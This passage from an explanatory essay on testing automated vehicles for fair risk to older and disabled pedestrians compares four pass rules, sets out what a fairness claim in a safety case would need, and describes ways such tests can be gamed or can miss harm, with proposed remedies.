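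From 2026, Euro NCAP's frontal crash tests consider a wider range of occupants, including older people, according to its announcement of the changes. But its pedestrian scenarios do not include an older adult.

### Four possible pass rules

A pass rule turns the results into a decision. In these formulas, r is a group's risk of serious injury per encounter with automated vehicles, h is its risk per encounter with human drivers, and n is the number of times a member of the group encounters automated vehicles in a year. The regulator chooses c, m, L and Y.

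| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cap on each group's risk ratio | r ÷ h ≤ c for every group |
| Non-inferiority margin | upper confidence limit of (r ÷ h) ≤ 1 + m for every group |
| Limit on the worst-off group's risk | highest r of any group ≤ L |
| Absolute limit per person per year | n × r ≤ Y for every group |

All four are proposals, though the margin comes from medical trials in which researchers test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the old one.

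With the cap set at 1, invented profile A fails because its ratio for older and disabled pedestrians and cyclists is 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5. Invented profile B passes because its ratio for the same group is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

Those figures are long-run averages, but an evaluator sees only one stretch of driving. Over 100 million miles, fleet A, which averages nine injuries, would have six or fewer and pass about 21% of the time. Fleet B, which averages five, would have seven or more and fail about 24% of the time. Uncertainty in the baseline can also reverse the result. If the true human figure were 4.5 injuries instead of six, B's ratio would be 1.11 and it would fail too.

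Under a simple cap, a fleet can pass by luck on little evidence. The non-inferiority margin puts the burden of proof on the company, which passes only when its data rule out a large increase in risk. Suppose the margin is 0.25 and the regulator wants 95% confidence. After 100 million miles and five injuries, B's ratio could be as high as 1.75, so B fails for now. If its injuries continued at the same rate, it would pass after about 340 million miles. Without a margin, it would need about 1.65 billion. The margin shortens the wait, but a profile that raises a group's risk by 10% could eventually pass.

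Simulated tests do not need that mileage, because an evaluator can repeat them until chance has little effect on the results. But more runs cannot reduce the uncertainty about whether the simulated people, streets and sensors are realistic.

The limit on the worst-off group's risk can be applied without a human baseline for each group. If L is six serious injuries per million encounters, the present figure for older and disabled people, A fails with nine and B passes with five. But the rule allows any increase in risk that stays within the limit. Younger pedestrians' risk could triple, from two injuries per million encounters to six, and the profile would still pass.

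An absolute yearly limit is the only one of the four that accounts for growing fleets. Suppose the limit is 12 serious injuries a year per 10,000 people, and each older or disabled person has 200 encounters a year. A would cause 18 serious injuries and fail, while B would cause 10 and pass. But if A frightened people into crossing half as often, it would cause 9 and pass. The limit would also have to cover all companies together, because two fleets could each stay within it but jointly exceed it.

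No single rule is enough, but a reasonable combination would apply the ratio cap to simulated results before release and the non-inferiority margin to injuries as the miles accumulate. The regulator could then check each year that the burden per person had not risen and the number of crossings had not fallen. It should choose the margin with the people who would bear the additional risk.

### The claim in a safety case

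*Toward a Harmonized Approach* divides a safety case into arguments about the product and arguments about the process the company used to develop it. It adds a "contextualization" argument, which explains the terms and setting to outsiders, and a "soundness" argument, which covers how the company looked for weaknesses in its own reasoning. A claim about fairness would need all four kinds of argument.

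One version of the claim might read:

> On the streets and at the hours it is designed for, version 5 of the driving profile does not put any group on the agreed list at materially greater risk of serious injury per encounter than human drivers do. For each group, the upper 95% confidence limit of the risk ratio is no more than 1.25.

To support it, the company would need:

- the list of groups, with a record of how older and disabled people helped to choose it;
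- counts of each group's crossings by type of street and time of day;
- a human baseline for each group, with its uncertainty;
- results from the full set of scenarios, including how early the vehicle detected each person and how much time it left them;
- track results that confirm the simulations, with mobility aids that were not in the training data;
- a monitoring plan that states in advance which results would suspend the profile;
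- a review by independent experts and disabled people who tried to disprove the claim.

A new company would not yet have enough injury data to meet the confidence limit. It would have to rely on simulation at first and state in the safety case that the claim is provisional. It could also cap the number of vehicles until it has enough mileage.

The risk ratio works as a global acceptance criterion for one group because it combines the risk from all the situations in which members of that group meet the vehicle. The company also needs scenario-based criteria, such as "the vehicle never enters a lane that a pedestrian is still crossing, however slowly", because the two kinds catch different failures. A vehicle with a ratio of 0.8 for all wheelchair users could still regularly fail to detect them at night. A vehicle could also stay within a small permitted risk in every scenario but injure too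 many people in total, because slow walkers meet some of those scenarios every day. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* acknowledges that how to connect the two kinds of criteria is still an open question. Until it is answered, it is safer to require the vehicle to pass both.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* also requires a company to keep meeting its criteria once the vehicles are on the road. This is why the claim above specifies a version of the profile. When the company releases version 6, the old evidence no longer supports the claim, and the company must show which results still apply.

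Koopman and Widen would go further and define a safety case to include their requirement that a vehicle meet every safety constraint. Then a good overall safety result could not make up for failing the fairness claim.

Regulators could encourage such claims without writing a new law. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe "acceptable means of compliance", non-binding procedures that an authority publishes as one recognised way to meet a rule. A company may use another method if it can show the result is equivalent. Britain could publish a fairness test in this form to give its draft principle on "disproportionate" risk a measurable meaning. Companies would then know in advance what evidence would satisfy the principle.

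### How the test can go wrong

A group that is too broad can hide harm to some of its members, as when injuries to wheelchair users double while those to older and disabled people as a whole fall. Testing many narrow groups, however, produces more false alarms. If an evaluator tests seven groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, a profile that is no worse than human drivers for anyone will fail for at least one group about 30% of the time. The evaluator can demand stronger evidence before failing a profile, but would then miss more real increases in injuries. A better remedy is to use injury statistics for broad groups and scenario tests for narrow ones. The evaluator could also base the estimate for wheelchair users partly on the results for everyone who crosses slowly, which makes the estimate steadier but hides part of any real difference.

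The test can miss harm to people who belong to more than one group, even when every group is a sensible size. Suppose human drivers injure 100 older people and 20 blind people, including five people who are both. An automated fleet injures 80 older people and 18 blind people, so both groups appear safer. But if ten of those victims are both older and blind, the risk to people with both characteristics has doubled. The remedy is to test combinations, such as an older blind pedestrian who pauses in the road at night. Testing all 21 possible pairs of seven groups would greatly increase the cost of track tests, so older and disabled people should help choose the pairs that matter most.

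Simulated pedestrians may all walk at the same speed. If every simulated older person crosses a seven-metre road at exactly 0.8 metres a second, a vehicle that allows nine seconds will never hit one. If half of real older people walk at 0.7 and half at 0.9, the average is the same, but the slower half need ten seconds and are still in the road when the vehicle arrives. To check for this, an evaluator can compare the simulated speeds with recordings of real people. Xu and Wang use the Wasserstein distance to measure how much movement differs between groups, and the same measure would work here. For walking speeds, it is the average amount by which the simulated speeds would have to change to match the real ones, in this case 0.1 metres a second. This would require recording paid volunteers, whose data would need strong protection because it could reveal their disabilities.

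Companies may also tune their vehicles to the test. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, describe cars that scored well in standard tests but lost much of their ability to avoid a collision when testers added a parked vehicle or a few traffic cones. One variation used a pedestrian dummy whose legs did not swing, which is worth repeating in a fairness test because a wheelchair user's legs do not swing either.

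Euro NCAP has the carmaker predict its results across a wide range of tests and then checks a random selection. The selection has to be large enough, because a vehicle that fails one variation in ten would pass three random checks 73% of the time but 20 checks only 12% of the time. The laboratory should also keep some of its wheelchair and cane models secret and replace them regularly, or developers will train their software to recognise those particular models. More checks mean more days on the track, and changing the equipment makes results harder to compare from year to year. Palao and colleagues give similar reasons for introducing their own variations in stages, with more planned for 2029.

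Finally, a company could pass the test by excluding the streets around hospitals, care homes and sheltered housing from the operational design domain, so that its vehicles rarely meet the people who live there. Suppose 40% of older people's crossings are on the excluded streets, and the risk ratio is 0.9 on the remaining streets but would be 1.6 on the excluded ones. If human drivers are equally dangerous in both places, the ratio for the whole city would be 1.18, which would fail a cap of 1.

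A company may be right to avoid a street its vehicles are not ready for, and forcing it to drive everywhere could be worse. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district where companies kept testing. To make an exclusion visible, the company would publish a map of the streets it covers and an estimate of how many of each group's crossings fall outside them. It would still run the scenarios for the excluded streets, and it would repeat the full assessment before expanding. This would delay some expansions and add testing costs. If the vehicles are safer than human drivers, people on the excluded streets would also wait longer for the benefit.
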